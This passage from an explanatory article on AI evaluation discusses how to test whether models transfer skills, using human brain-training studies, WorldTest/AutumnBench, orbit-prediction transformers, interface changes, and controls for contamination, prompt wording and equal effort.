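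Larger studies have had similar results. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported that 11,430 people who did online brain training for six weeks got better at the exercises but not at other tests, even closely related ones. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed studies of memory training and found improvement on similar memory tasks, but no convincing improvement in reasoning when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

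Broader training can raise intelligence scores more than a brain-training course does. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Schooling lasts much longer than a brain-training course and covers many skills, some of which intelligence tests use directly.

The mathematics training in Ren's study had much larger effects on other subjects than brain training has in people. This does not mean that models are better at far transfer in general, because the model had already been trained on text about science and programming, and the mathematics training may mostly have taught it to use that knowledge. The human reviews also had stricter requirements for comparison groups. Researchers who compare a model trained on mathematics only with one that received no additional training can't separate the effect of mathematics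 from the effect of additional training of any kind.

### A new task in an explored world

A player can win a game without understanding it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game. Evaluators can test for reusable knowledge by letting a model explore a world freely before giving it a task there.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, call this procedure WorldTest. The agent may explore for as long as it likes and reset the world at any time. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details. It then receives one of three types of task:

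- **Prediction.** It watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the missing part of the final picture from six options.
- **Change detection.** It has to notice when one of the world's rules changes.
- **Planning.** It has to bring part of the world into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

The AutumnBench benchmark has 129 tasks, three in each of 43 small grid worlds. The worlds include simulations of growing plants and building sandcastles. The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. People scored higher than the models on all three types of task.

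People also reset the worlds and waited to see what happened more often than the models did. Each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, while the two combined made up no more than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat a similar series of actions, much as an experimenter repeats a procedure with one change. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove resets caused the better scores.

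The scoring favored the human participants. The researchers set the human score for each task at the 80th percentile of 20 attempts because some paid participants made little effort. If only 5 of the 20 people solved a task, the human score could still be 100%. Each model had one attempt. But people saw a moving display with a fixed pace, while models read each grid as text and had no time limit.

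A low score also doesn't show why the model failed. It may have explored badly, or it may have seen everything it needed and drawn the wrong conclusion. Evaluators could separate these by giving the model a record of exploration by someone who solved the task. If the model then solved it too, its own exploration was probably the weak point. The models tested on AutumnBench are old, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose rapidly during 2026, so newer models might not do as badly.

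### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also learn about a world from recorded data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million sequences of planets' positions in simulated solar systems. Its only task was to predict the planets' next positions, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

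The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits. The researchers gave the network limited further training on a different task, predicting the force on each planet, to find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

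The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was correct. One was the cosine of a cosine and did not include distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, but it had an advantage because the network had to work out the masses and velocities from a list of positions.

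The researchers found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. But when the researchers then trained them to draw the board, the networks often drew one that had some pieces wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the position to propose legal moves, but not the whole position.

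Learning the moves still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained to judge which colour had more pieces was right 75% of the time without earlier training on the moves and 96% with it. Training on one task can therefore help a model considerably with another, even if the model has an incomplete picture of the world behind its data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network's design had made the law hard to learn. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never learned an accurate map of positions. Without one, it could not calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

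Liu and colleagues instead gave a network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When given a long stretch of the orbit, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. A network given only the most recent positions developed an internal representation of force, because it had no long curve to continue and had to use how the planet's motion was changing.

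The reply shows that transformers can avoid the failure. It also supports the original warning, since networks can predict orbits well in either Kepler's way or Newton's. However, knowing which law they were looking for helped the researchers choose the changes, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have that help.

Vafa's group also ran a small test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so the test mainly measured whether they would recognise where it applied.

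### The same task through another interface

Evaluators can also keep the rules, goal and scoring the same and change only how information reaches the model or how the model acts. Examples include the box search, where GPT-5 did much better when the pictures came with text, and the robot experiments that gave models different levels of control.

A task-transfer test can separate perception problems from reasoning problems only if the new interface doesn't supply part of the solution. Suppose a model fails to escape a maze shown as a picture but succeeds when it reads a list of walls and doors. If the list contains everything in the picture, the model probably had trouble seeing the maze. If the list includes only the doors on the way out, it gives away most of the answer. Giving both versions to people helps reveal whether the list makes the maze easier to solve.

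Evaluators can also remove information that the task supposedly requires. *NewtPhys* (2026) asked models about the physical properties of objects in videos, such as the mass of a board game. It then covered the object, and 12 of 31 models did better. A model can guess the mass of a board game from general knowledge, so its score with the object visible was weak evidence that it had judged the mass from the video.

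Success through two interfaces is better evidence of a flexible ability than success through one, but it doesn't show that the model would succeed through a third, especially one with a time limit.

### Other controls

A task that seems new may already have appeared in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated passages. Such searches reduce the risk but can miss reworded copies, and they cannot cover training data that a developer keeps private. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a re-analysis of Tabula-8B, a language model trained to make predictions from tables. The re-analysis found test material in the training data that the standard method for removing duplicates had missed.

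In the same re-analysis, researchers trained Tabula-8B's base model to follow instructions, without any tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. Most of Tabula-8B's performance therefore did not require training on tables. Comparing Tabula-8B only with the base model without further training could have greatly overstated the benefit of training on tables.

The wording of a prompt can change a score too. Zimmerman's group used three versions of most prompts, and Warrier's group recommends reporting results for several versions. A before-and-after comparison should also use the same prompts both times. On two of the eight benchmarks in *SPIRAL*, the untrained model's prompt included worked examples, which complicates the comparison with the trained versions.

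Tools and the harness should also be the same across tasks. If a model can run code on the familiar task but not on the altered one, its score may fall only because it can no longer run code. People in the comparison group should have a notepad if the model can keep notes.

Equal effort is harder to define. Evaluators can match the number of attempts, the time or the cost, but matching one may leave the others very unequal. The same problem arises in training. Ren's group trained two copies of a model for the same number of steps. One made eight passes through 2,500 examples and scored 59.9% on the science questions, while the other made one pass through about 20,000 examples and scored 46.8%. A study should therefore report how it matched training.

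### Conclusions from success and failure

Each design supports a different conclusion:

| Design | What success supports | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered task | The model can apply the changed rule | Whether the new version was simply harder |
| Training on another subject | The training improved something that both tasks use | Whether longer training or better examples would transfer |
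| New task in an explored world | The model learned something reusable about that world | Whether it explored badly or misused what it saw |
| Changed interface | The ability does not depend on one interface | Whether perception, action or reasoning failed |

These conclusions assume that the controls are in place. A single well-controlled success can refute a claim that models cannot do something, and Zimmerman's group uses its results this way. To show that a model does it reliably, evaluators need many attempts on varied tasks. A claim of far transfer also requires target tasks that differ in more than subject, since a model that moves from mathematics to law may still be answering written questions in both subjects.

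One clear failure refutes the claim that a high score guarantees success elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. None of Zhang's 15 runs in Decay World passed, yet if the runs were independent and equally difficult, a model with a true pass rate of 18% would still pass none of them one time in twenty. The case for a real limit is stronger if the model also fails with different prompts, suitable tools and more time, while people with the same help succeed. Even then, the conclusion applies only to that version of the model, so evaluators have to repeat the test for each new version.
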